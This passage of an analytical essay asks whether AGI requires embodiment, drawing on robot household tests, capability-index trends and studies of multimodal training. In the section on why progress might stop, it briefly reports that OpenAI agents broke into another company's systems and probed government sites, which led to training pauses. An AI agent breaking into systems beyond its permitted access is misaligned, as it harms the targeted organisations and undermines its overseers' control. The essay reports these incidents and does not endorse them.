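as large as possible, averaged over all the recordings. In other words, the model learns which movements are likely to come next in a given situation. Most of the company's robots receive 50 commands per second. The model predicts 50 commands at a time, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model predicts again from new images.

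Most training of this kind uses recordings of robots under human control. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A person moves a copy of the robot's arms, or wears a virtual-reality headset, and steers the robot through the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times.

A model that learns only from such recordings never moves anything during training and relies on movements that somebody else chose, as V-JEPA 2 did. π0.7 is a less clear case because its training data also includes attempts that earlier models made on their own, many of them failures. The developers labelled recordings with their speed, their quality on a scale from one to five, and any mistakes. When they use the robot, they ask for quality five and no mistakes. The model can therefore learn from a clumsy attempt without copying it.

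### π0.5 and π0.7

In 2025, Physical Intelligence released π0.5, its first model for robots working in homes they had never seen. The company trained it on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots like those in its tests, plus data from other robots and the web. It also trained versions that each left out one data source, to find out which sources mattered.

| Training data | Success rate, familiar kinds of object | Instructions followed, unfamiliar kinds of object |
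|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 80% |
| Without data from other types of robot | 67% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many homes | 57% | 33% |

The two columns measure different things, so the useful comparisons are between rows. The web data made no real difference when the robot handled familiar objects, but it helped the robot follow instructions about unfamiliar ones. Data from robots in many different places mattered much more in both cases. But the comparison understates the value of images and text, because even the version without web data started from a model already trained on images and text.

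The company tested π0.7, which came out in April 2026, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data. The robot received 14 sequences of three to six instructions, for example to tidy things away or clean up a spill. The score was the percentage of individual instructions it followed correctly, so it earned credit for partly completed sequences. By this measure π0.7 did much better than π0.5.

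Physical Intelligence had collected nearly all its folding data on a small, light robot with two arms. It then tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a much larger and heavier pair of arms, for which it had no folding data. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice at steering robots, succeeded in 80.6% when they first tried to fold shirts with the large arms.

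People using the small robot had often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suited the large arms better. The model's success rate improved when a second model supplied pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues built that second model from an image generator trained on web data, so images from the web helped the robot adapt to a new body.

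The model could also operate an espresso machine, a task it was trained on, and press the plunger of a French press, which its makers had not deliberately trained it to do. Both tasks are parts of the coffee test, but neither requires a robot to find everything it needs in a stranger's kitchen.

Longer unfamiliar jobs were harder. The robot failed when asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it could load the fryer if a person talked it through each step. The developers then used those spoken instructions to train a planner. With the planner, the robot could do the job by itself about as well as it had with a person's guidance, and the training required no new movement recordings. HomeBody divides the work in much the same way.

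Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that it is hard to establish whether a task is new, because such a large and varied data set may contain related skills.

### Figure's 30 homes

Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model, published on 17 September 2026, was larger and had a stricter success criterion. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the company rented 30 homes around San Francisco for the test. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already taught it to tidy, fold towels and make beds in other places.

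The company set the criteria before it started, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026):

- **Living room:** put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, in at most a minute per toy.
- **Towels:** fold each towel so that its corners nearly touch, in at most three minutes, and put them all in a basket.
- **Bed:** move both pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and smooth out the duvet, in at most a minute for each pillow and each side.

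The robot got no credit for completing part of a chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure used one version of the model for each chore and did not adjust it between homes.

Figure also tested versions of Helix 2.5 that were identical except that they skipped *pretraining*, the general first stage of training. Helix 2.5's pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) copied the numbers from Figure's chart.

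| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| **All three** | **35 of 420 (8%)** | **237 of 420 (56%)** |

Figure's text gives the success rate without pretraining as 9%, and most news reports repeat that number, but Park points out that the counts in the chart give 8.3%. The counts are safer to rely on, and they imply that pretraining made success almost seven times as likely.

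All these numbers come from Figure, which sells the robot. The 420 attempts also aren't fully independent, because the robot tried each chore four or five times in each home, so one awkward bed could cause several failures. Still, chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 35 and 237 successes.

The whole-task rates hide how well the robot handled individual objects. Suppose there were 14 toys and that the robot had the same chance of dealing with each one, independently of the others. A 40% chance of tidying them all then implies a success rate of

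0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

per toy, or about one failure in 16. To tidy the whole room 99% of the time, the robot could afford only one failure in about 1,400 toys. The real failures probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate. But it explains how a robot can look competent in a video and still be nearly useless to a busy family.

Epoch AI's independent review of autonomous robots, by Rivière and Denain, assesses each task on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well the skill transfers to new places and objects. On these criteria, Figure's test is most impressive on transfer and much weaker on reliability, and its limit of three minutes per towel is generous. Rivière and Denain published the review in February, so it doesn't cover Helix 2.5 or π0.7. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not yet solved.

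### Holson's Olympics

Companies choose which results to publish, so tasks that an outsider sets in advance are especially useful. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold medals in five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet jobs. The bronze medal for laundry was for folding an inside-out T-shirt, and the gold was for hanging up a men's dress shirt that started with a sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button.

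Holson chose the tasks to expose four limits of robots at the time: no force feedback at the wrist, little control over individual fingers, no sense of touch, and accuracy of only one to three centimetres. He guessed that robots were three to ten years away from doing the dress shirt task.

Within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including washing a window, spreading peanut butter and using a dog-poop bag. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. His original post gave a longer estimate for the shirt, so he may be remembering his predictions as bolder than they were. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

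He was most surprised that the winning robots had no force sensors, which he had thought they would need to insert a key or spread peanut butter. A camera near the robot's fingers shows how the rubber bends and the bread squashes, and the model can infer the forces from that. "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators," he said.

But the games didn't measure how often a robot succeeded at a task. Holson accepted an uncut video at normal speed, so a team could win a medal with its one success in 50 attempts. Holson himself thinks the biggest remaining obstacles are reliability and safety. He says a robot that does well in a video might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards handling more situations takes about ten times as much data. He draws a comparison with Waymo, which had cars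 on public roads in 2009 but didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

His new estimate of "at least six years" is a lower bound, as "at least 15" was, so it doesn't mean he expects good home robots in 2032. He has brought the earliest date he finds plausible nine years closer, mainly because useful demonstrations in human surroundings came much sooner than he expected.

### Brooks on touch

Humanoid companies hoped that robots could learn to use their hands from videos of people. In the month that Holson published his challenges, Rodney Brooks argued in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this would fail because the videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks also argued that machine learning's successes in speech, images and text relied on decades of experience in capturing the right kind of data,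 and that nobody has comparable experience with touch.

He illustrated the point with an experiment in which a person picked up a match and lit it. When researchers numbed the person's fingertips, the same job took about four times as long.

To win the medals for the key and the peanut butter, robots could take up to ten times as long as Holson needed himself. The person with numb fingertips would have been well within that limit. The medals are therefore evidence that these tasks are possible without touch, but not that robots without touch can match human hands. Brooks hasn't softened his view since, and in January 2026 he predicted that the hands of robots in everyday use would remain far worse than human hands for at least another ten years.

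The test will become less clear as companies add touch sensors. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that Figure's current robot has fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. Ordinary video can't teach a robot how to interpret those sensors. If only robots with touch sensors became dexterous, Brooks would have been right about the missing data.

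That would not mean that a robot has to gather the data with its own hands. People could wear gloves that record what they feel, and a robot could learn from those recordings. Brooks's argument about touch is therefore closer to View 2 than his 1990 work was. It identifies a kind of data that robots lack but doesn't show that learning requires a body.

### Whose experience made the robots better?

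Even a robot that did every chore perfectly would not confirm that AGI requires embodiment, because all three views allow for good robots. The views differ on whether robots would improve mainly through their own experience (View 1), video (View 2) or better general models (View 3).

Helix 2.5 fits View 2 best. Figure started it from random weights and pretrained it only on Index, whereas the previous version, Helix 02, started from a model trained on images and text. People record Index with a smartphone app and wearable cameras, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. None of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of the collection, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), so the robot wasn't just learning from recordings of the chores it was tested on. Helix 2.5 also needed half as much training data for a specific chore as Helix 02, and it was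 about as successful in unseen homes as Helix 02 was in a place where it had trained.

Figure didn't test a version pretrained on text, so the experiment doesn't show that text is useless. Holson thinks pretraining on text and images helps a great deal. He says a model that can already recognize a teapot doesn't have to work out geometry before it learns to pick one up. π0.5 had trouble with unfamiliar objects when it was trained without web data, which is some evidence for this.

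Some evidence also supports View 1. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 without the recordings of robots acting on their own, it did worse on the tasks they compared, especially in how many it completed per hour. Those recordings came from earlier models, some of which had improved by trial and error. This suggests that acting helps a robot become fast and dexterous, even if a later model can get much of the benefit from recordings.

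Figure also relies on a body for part of the training. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a small network that coordinates the robot's balance and posture. The network learned to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement entirely in simulation, using over 200,000 parallel environments. A simulated body counts as a body here, so Helix 02 had large-scale bodily training. But that training taught it to stay upright and coordinate its limbs, the skills for which one would most expect a body to matter.

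The closest thing to a robot skill learned without any robot data comes from Figure's *Project Go-Big*. The company says its robots could navigate cluttered rooms after training only on first-person video of people. If that is right, robots can learn where to walk entirely from the recorded movements of human bodies. The result would be cleaner if the robots had also learned how to walk from the video.

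These results suggest that a robot can learn what things are, where to go and roughly how to handle objects from people's words, pictures and videos. Robot data still seems important for controlling its particular limbs well. The results are only modest evidence against versions of View 1 on which all physical understanding has to come from one's own actions, because the best robots still combine several kinds of training. None of these tests measured whether robot data also improves general reasoning.

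A better experiment would compare robots with identical bodies and the same training budget. One group would learn mainly from text and images, another from videos of people, and a third from its own attempts. All the robots would then get the same small amount of practice at each chore before being tested in the same unseen homes. A large and lasting lead for the third group would support View 1. A lead for either of the others would suggest that a robot's own experience matters mostly for refining what it has learned from other sources.

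### What better robots do to the forecast

In the formula for the expected wait, better robots shorten *E*, the wait by the embodied route. Take someone who gives the necessity claim a probability of 30%, expects the embodied route to take 20 years, and expects the faster of the two routes to take five. Their expected wait is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 years.

If better robots persuade them that the embodied route will take only 12 years, the expected wait falls to

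0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 5 = 7.1 years.

The forecast has moved by more than two years, although the person's belief in the claim hasn't changed. These numbers are for someone who means cognitive AGI. A full-task AGI must eventually work with a capable robot, however it learned, so slow progress in robotics can push back the forecast even of someone who is certain that bodily training is unnecessary.

But chores are only a small part of full-task AGI. A robot that folds towels in any home still can't do a plumber's job, which involves cramped spaces, a lot of force and expensive mistakes. If Holson is right that each step towards generality takes ten times as much data, there may be further to go than the jump from 8% to 56% suggests.

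Fox reports that Figure's Index grows by about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second. At that rate, Figure would gather a million hours, about as much video as V-JEPA 2 was trained on, in under three weeks. Figure reports that performance improved consistently as it added more of this data, but it's unclear how long that will continue.

### If robots keep failing

Suppose that robots in 2032 still need help in most unfamiliar homes. What that would show depends on the kind of AGI.

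It would show very little about whether cognitive AGI requires a body, but people who think a body is necessary would have to forecast a later date for AGI.

One kind of failure would count against View 1, though. If robots with good bodies and a sense of touch had many years of their own experience and still became neither reliable at chores nor better at reasoning, it would be harder to believe that general intelligence grows out of bodily experience. A defender could still say that a body is necessary but not sufficient.

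For full-task AGI, continued failure would matter much more, since a system that can't reliably make a bed in a stranger's home doesn't match people at physical tasks. But the failure alone wouldn't reveal its cause, which might be weak hands, poor sensors, too little data or a model that chose the wrong movements. Some obstacles have little to do with intelligence. Holson notes that a two-legged robot has to move fast and forcefully to catch itself when it stumbles, which makes it dangerous to be near, and he would rather give home robots wheels.

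Having a skilled person steer the same robot can help narrow down the cause of a failure. If the person can do the chore easily and the model can't, the hardware is good enough and the problem is the model. If both fail, the hardware is probably a large part of the problem. In the shirt-folding test, people and π0.7 had almost the same success rate, which suggests that the arms were hard to use for anyone new to them. More practice might have helped the people more than the model, so the result doesn't settle whether the hardware or the model is the main limit. Repeating the comparison in Figure's 30 homes, after the operators had practised with the robot, would be much more informative.

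If people could steer the robots through nearly every chore, the next step would be to find out which training lets the robots do as well on their own. The strongest support for the claim that full-task AGI requires bodily training would be a long period in which robots kept improving by learning from their own attempts, while more text, images and human video no longer helped, even with recordings of touch added. Figure's plans could provide part of that test. The company has committed $3.5 billion to computing, and the first new chips are due to start running in the second half of 2027. If its success rate in new homes stays near 56% after that much more training on human behaviour, the case that robots need their own experience will look considerably stronger.

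## Whether a plateau in text-only systems would support the claim

Some people argue that if language models trained on text stop improving, they must have learned all they can from it, and further progress will require a body. Similarly, if a robot stopped improving however many recordings it learned from, people would suspect that the recordings lacked something.

### What a plateau would look like

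A single benchmark can't show a plateau in ability, because its scores level off near 100% even if ability keeps rising. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale with no maximum. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

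In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with six points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. The trend predicted a score of about 168 for early November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the top of that range.

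Progress inside Anthropic may be faster still. According to Globaia's summary of a November report by METR, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index, up from about 15 before. METR saw no clear bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms for the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

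A plateau that began today would take a while to show. If nobody beat 174, the record would stay above Epoch's trend line until about April 2027 and within the 90% interval until about August. A reasonable rule would be to call it a plateau only if the best scores at several companies rise at less than half their earlier rate for at least a year, while those companies keep increasing the computing power they use for training.

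A search for a plateau needs a curve that can flatten, such as two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Epoch AI fits several curves to the scores, but many of them can only bend upwards because Epoch was testing for acceleration.

Performance on practical work could level off while benchmark scores kept rising. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that abilities inside OpenAI and Google have grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts imply. But slower growth than forecast isn't a plateau. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

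### Strong models that learned only from text

The rising ECI record is weak evidence about text-only training, because the systems that set it also learn from images. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra takes images as well as text, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports the same of Claude Fable 5.2. If these systems stopped improving, disembodied systems would have plateaued, which is more relevant to the claim that AGI requires embodiment than a plateau in text-only systems.

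The best text-only models have mostly been open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare four of them with multimodal models released at about the same time.

| Text-only model | ECI | Multimodal model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version (March 2025) | 137.1 | Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 133.0 |
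| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 149.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 153.3 |

Only the pair from spring 2025 allows a rough comparison of training computation, because both developers published the necessary figures. A standard estimate is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 4 Maverick has 17 billion active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, for a total of about 2.2 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, the text-only model, used about 1.5 times as much computation and scored four points higher. Training on images gave Maverick no obvious advantage, but the two companies also used different data and methods.

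The other pairs look better for multimodal training. DeepSeek's reasoning models gained only about eight points a year between R1 and V3.2, while the frontier gained 14. Someone looking for a slowdown in text-only systems could start with that gap. However, OpenAI probably also used far more computing power, which could explain the gap even if training on images made no difference.

Comparing two of Moonshot's Kimi models helps a little to separate the two explanations. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, added image input and scored 148.2, about two points more than the text-only K2 Thinking had scored less than three months earlier. The frontier trend would have predicted a gain of about three points over that time. If a lack of images had been holding Kimi back, we would expect a larger gain.

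Even these text-only models may have learned from images indirectly, since developers often train on text from other models, some of which were trained on images.

### Other reasons for progress to stop

A shortage of good text is the explanation closest to the embodiment argument, because in both cases models have learned what they can from their training data. But if a text shortage caused the plateau, more disembodied data should restart progress. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) describes models trained on images of document pages, including their figures, equations and layout. These models consistently did better than models trained on the plain text of the same documents. If text ran short, developers could get more out of the documents they already have, without using robots or video.

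Progress could also stall because developers run short of computing power or the money to pay for it. In that case, the largest training runs would stop growing, but small experiments would still improve as expected with each increase in computing power. Such a halt wouldn't meet the definition of a plateau, which requires training effort to keep growing. But outsiders often can't see how much computing power a company uses for training, so they could easily mistake the halt for a plateau.

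The training objective may cause a plateau even when data and computing power are plentiful, and something like this seems to have happened already. OpenAI recently published how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that this measure barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI scores rose from 126 to 153. The gains came almost entirely from later stages of training, particularly from teaching models to reason.

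This is the closest thing to a real plateau in the data, and it ended without embodiment. Someone who saw only the pretraining scores in 2025 could have concluded that language models had reached their limit. The episode is imperfect evidence, because OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and changed how it splits text into tokens during the period. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

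Scores can also level off because the tests have become too easy for the models. This happened with FrontierMath Tier 4 in September, and it would happen with the ECI if nobody added harder benchmarks. The remedy is to give the models tied near the top a much harder test. If their scores spread out again, the plateau came from the limits of the old tests rather than those of the models.

Finally, developers can stop on purpose. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had broken into another company's systems. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved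 the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

At 14 points a year, a two-week pause holds back about half a point of progress, too little to notice. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A nine-month pause by all the leading companies would hold back about ten points and look like a plateau on a chart of public models. An announced pause would be easy to identify, but a company that quietly withheld its best model would have the same effect on the chart. Evaluators would need access to unreleased models to distinguish this from a real plateau.

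### How far a plateau should move belief

Any of these could stop progress whether or not AGI requires a body, so a plateau would be only a little more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone gives the claim a probability of 30%, and thinks a plateau in text-only systems within five years has a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing the plateau would raise their probability for the claim from 30% to 39%.

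The 40% has to include View 2, which also predicts a plateau. If video then restarted progress, most of the support for View 1 would disappear. Evidence for the necessity claim would grow considerably only if systems still failed to improve after developers had tried video, software tools, better objectives and much more computing power.

A plateau would delay the forecast even for someone who drew no conclusion about bodies. Take the person from the robot example, who expects the embodied route to take 20 years and the faster route five, for an expected wait of 9.5 years. If a plateau persuades them that the faster route will take eight years and raises their belief in the claim to 39%, the new expected wait is

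0.39 × 20 + 0.61 × 8 ≈ 12.7 years.

About two of the 3.2 extra years come from slower progress on the faster route, and only about one from the stronger belief in the claim.

### A comparison of four kinds of training

Waiting for a plateau is a poor way to test the claim, because everyone will then argue about the cause. An experiment could vary the training directly. Researchers would train four groups of models from scratch with the same total computing power:

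- a *text group*, which learns only from text;
- a *video group*, which learns from text and recorded video;
- a *simulator group*, which learns from text and from controlling a body in a simulated world;
- a *robot group*, which learns from text and from controlling a real robot.

All four would then take the same tests, which would have no physical content. A test of stacking blocks, for instance, would only show that models get better at handling blocks by practising with them. The models might instead have to prove new theorems, learn the grammar of an invented language from a short description, or find the flaw in a legal argument. The researchers would write the tests after training had finished, so that no group could have memorised the answers.

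| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| **1. A body is necessary** | The simulator and robot groups beat the text and video groups, by a margin that grows as models get larger |
| **2. Grounding or a world model is necessary** | The video and simulator groups beat the text group, and a real robot adds little |
| **3. Text, images and digital interaction can suffice** | All the groups do about equally well, or the text group wins because it spent its whole budget on text |

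The simulator group needs an extra comparison, because its simulated world might contain more useful material than the video does. The comparison could follow the design of Held and Hein's kitten experiment. Each model that controls a simulated body would be paired with a second model that learns from a recording of everything the first saw and did but never chooses a movement. If the two did equally well, any advantage over the video group would be due to the experience itself rather than to controlling a body.

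Equal computing power also means that a model using half of it on video trains on half as much text, so it may do worse for that reason alone. A second version of the experiment would give every group the same text and add the other training on top. If the robot group did better only in the second version, its experience would be useful, but no more useful than the text it replaced in the first.

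### Whether seeing helps with language

Researchers have compared training on text alone with training on text and images many times, mostly on a small scale. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) found that images helped models learn words more efficiently, but almost only when the models had very little data. Ordinary text sometimes cancelled out the benefit.

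The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) sets the limit at 100 million. If sight or interaction were important for learning language, one might expect them to help most when text is this limited. In the first round, one track let teams add data other than language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entries in that track tended to do worse than those in the track with the smallest text allowance.

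Later BabyLM rounds had a multimodal track, and the organisers suggested a data set for it that was half plain text and half captioned images. Entries in this track are tested on language alone and on tasks with images (*BabyLM Turns 3*, 2025). In the 2024 round, no multimodal entry beat the organisers' baseline models. This is weak evidence against the idea that vision makes language much easier to learn. But competition entries differ in many ways, and teams have had much more practice at training on text.

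A more careful study shows that such comparisons can mislead. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) describes small models whose language scores fell when they were trained on images and text together. The researchers then trained a control model on the same language data in the same order, without the images. The model with images scored slightly higher than this control, by 1.85 points, on BLiMP, which tests whether a model rates grammatical sentences as more likely than ungrammatical ones. Much of the original fall seems to have come from changes to the text and its presentation.

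The gain is uncertain. The researchers ran the comparison three times from different random starting points and got differences of 2.23, 0.28 and 3.04 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.67 to 5.37, so the images may have had no effect or done some harm. With the same average and spread, about five runs would have excluded zero.

At a larger scale, images also have almost no overall effect on language. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compares matched training runs with and without the content of the images. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks were nearly the same at every model size, though the models trained with the image content did better on coding, general understanding and common sense. View 3 predicts the nearly equal averages, while a supporter of View 2 would hope to see the gain in common sense.

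*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) is the study closest to the four-way comparison. It compared a text-only model with one trained on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion of video, captioned images and action data. The added data barely affected language ability. After both models were trained to answer questions about pictures, the model trained on the mixture did better, but this test includes visual content. The study also combined video and action data in one mixture, and the model learned from a fixed data set instead of choosing actions itself.

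Visual training can also harm a model if developers handle it badly. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), a small model lost 23.5 points on a test of school mathematics after it learned to follow instructions about images, though its knowledge and common sense hardly changed. All the examples in that final stage included images, and earlier researchers had reduced such losses by mixing in plain text, so the result is better evidence about the training mixture than about sight.

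### Whether robot training helps or harms general abilities

View 1 implies that learning to control a robot should make a model better at other things. But developers who turn a vision-language model into a robot controller often find that it loses much of what it had learned before.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) gives the most extreme example. On POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object appears in a picture, Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before robot training and 0.04% after training only on robot movements. Guessing yes or no would normally score far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, and the score exaggerates how much it had forgotten about objects. Mixing robot data with an equal amount of general data about images didn't prevent the damage.

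*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), by contrast, calls mixed training effective against forgetting. Both views may be right for the models and mixtures they concern, in which case forgetting depends on the training recipe and isn't an inevitable effect of learning to move.

Several methods reduce the loss. *Actions as Language* (2025) puts the robot's movements into words, so that the new data looks more like what the model already knew, and changes only a small part of the network. The model kept its core abilities in tests that included more than 800 trials with real robots. *LangForce* (2026) trains the robot's movements to depend more strongly on the instruction, which also preserves general abilities. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges the parameters of a finished robot model to recover lost abilities without further training.

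These methods aim to restore the model's original abilities. None of the studies reports that controlling a robot made a model better at mathematics, planning or argument. This is only weak evidence against the version of View 1 on which bodily experience improves thinking in general, because the studies were not designed to look for such improvements. The models had already learned from a vast amount of text and images, and the robot training mostly taught them to copy recorded movements, which is very different from growing up acting in the world, as a child does.

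### How large a difference would matter

A statistically clear lead for the robot group would not be enough to support the claim that AGI requires embodiment. At its current pace, the frontier gains one ECI point in less than four weeks. If experience with a body added one point, developers without robots could make up the difference within a month through ordinary progress.

A more useful question is how much extra computing power the text group would need to match the robot group. Globaia estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage takes about a year and a half to overcome. A disadvantage of that size would matter a great deal to a company choosing what to build and would support the claim that bodies are the practical route to AGI, but it would not make them necessary.

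The necessity claim predicts a limit that more computing power can't remove. Researchers often describe how a model's error rate falls with computing power *C* by a curve of the form

error = floor + *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

A disadvantage that text-only systems can eventually overcome changes *a*, whereas a missing ingredient raises the floor. To support View 1, the experiment would have to show that the text and video groups have a higher floor than the groups with bodies on tests unrelated to bodies.

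Small experiments can miss a difference in floors. Suppose the text group has a floor of 20% and an *a* of 30%, the robot group has a floor of 10% and an *a* of 40%, and *b* is 0.3 for both. With one unit of computing power, each group gets half the answers wrong. With a thousand units, the error rates are about 24% and 15%. Researchers who ran only the one-unit experiment would report that the robot had made no difference.

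The experiment therefore needs several model sizes, and several runs at each size to separate a real difference from chance. *More Than Seeing* covers a range of sizes, and its nearly identical curves are not evidence that images lower the floor on text benchmarks overall. Nobody has published similar curves for models that learned by controlling a body.

The robot group would be the hardest to run. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a world at once, while a real robot gains only one hour of experience per hour, so matching the computing power of a large text run would take an enormous fleet of robots. Researchers could begin with the text, video and simulator groups and the passenger control, which need no hardware beyond computers. If the simulator group's lead over its passengers grew, that would be the best evidence yet for View 1 and would justify the expense of the robot group.

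## Versions of the claim that no observation could count against

A single disembodied AGI would refute the necessity claim, but only if people agreed that it was both disembodied and an AGI. A defender of the claim can reject any candidate by deciding that it has a body or that it isn't an AGI. Sometimes the defender will be right. But if someone changes the claim after a contrary result, and the change does nothing except save the claim, the change is an *ad hoc adjustment*.

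Few researchers in this debate have clearly chosen a definition to escape a contrary result. They published most of their definitions before any disembodied system came close to general ability, so they had no such result to escape. But some of the definitions have gaps that a defender of the claim could later use to dismiss contrary evidence, and closing them is easier now, while nobody knows which side would benefit.

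### Counting more things as a body

Fellous and colleagues define an embodied system as one that is autonomous, receives inputs from an environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A coding agent comes close to meeting this definition, since it reads error messages and changes files. They add that "in general" such a system has a body with physical constraints. This requirement would exclude the agent, but a reader could take "in general" to allow exceptions. If the agent became a cognitive AGI, one person could therefore use the definition to argue that the embodiment claim had been refuted, while another could use it to call the agent the first embodied AGI.

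Tan and Jaiswal leave a similar gap. They allow the environment to be "physical or virtual", but they also say that people don't generally regard the worlds of Atari and strategy games as embodied, without saying whether they agree. A system that had learned partly by playing games could therefore count as embodied or not, and people would be tempted to decide which after seeing how well it did.

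A defender can also say that a system meets the embodiment requirement because its knowledge came from people with bodies. Tan and Jaiswal call the explanation of why a ripe banana is safe "rooted in embodiment", which is true of the knowledge's origin. But every language model would meet a requirement defined this way.

Narrowing the meaning of "embodied" has the opposite effect. Since 1991 Rodney Brooks has distinguished *situated* machines, which respond directly to the world around them, from *embodied* ones, which interact with it physically through their bodies. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a robot with an expressive face that holds a conversation as situated but not really embodied, because it has no physical interaction with its surroundings. He thinks many companies now train humanoids without accounting for forces and inertia, as if they were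 "just apps with legs and arms".

Suppose the claim is that AGI requires training through a body in Brooks's demanding sense. A humanoid trained the way he criticises would refute this claim if it reached AGI, even though it has arms and legs. The narrower definition allows more possible counterexamples, so adopting it is hard to call an evasion. A change of definition that removes possible counterexamples deserves more suspicion, especially if one of them has just been found.

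### Writing physical tasks into AGI

A defender can also raise the standard for AGI. Tan and Jaiswal begin their case for embodiment by saying that general-purpose robots are probably the most common application behind the interest in AGI, and that an AGI running such a robot has to understand the physical world and its own body. They call this the clearest argument, "but perhaps least interesting". It shows only that a system must be able to do physical tasks if the definition of AGI includes them.

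They expect critics to reply that AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning, while motor control belongs to robotics. They answer that one could exclude vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning remained. This is a fair warning about convenient definitions, but people routinely accept that someone can be generally intelligent without being able to see, and Stephen Hawking did theoretical physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. He had grown up with a working body, so his case isn't evidence about whether a system needs one in training. It does show that the ability to load a dishwasher isn't part of what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence.

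The claim becomes unfalsifiable if someone predicts that disembodied systems will fail at intellectual work and then, when they succeed, says that AGI always required physical abilities too. Someone who is interested in full-task AGI can avoid this problem by saying so from the start.

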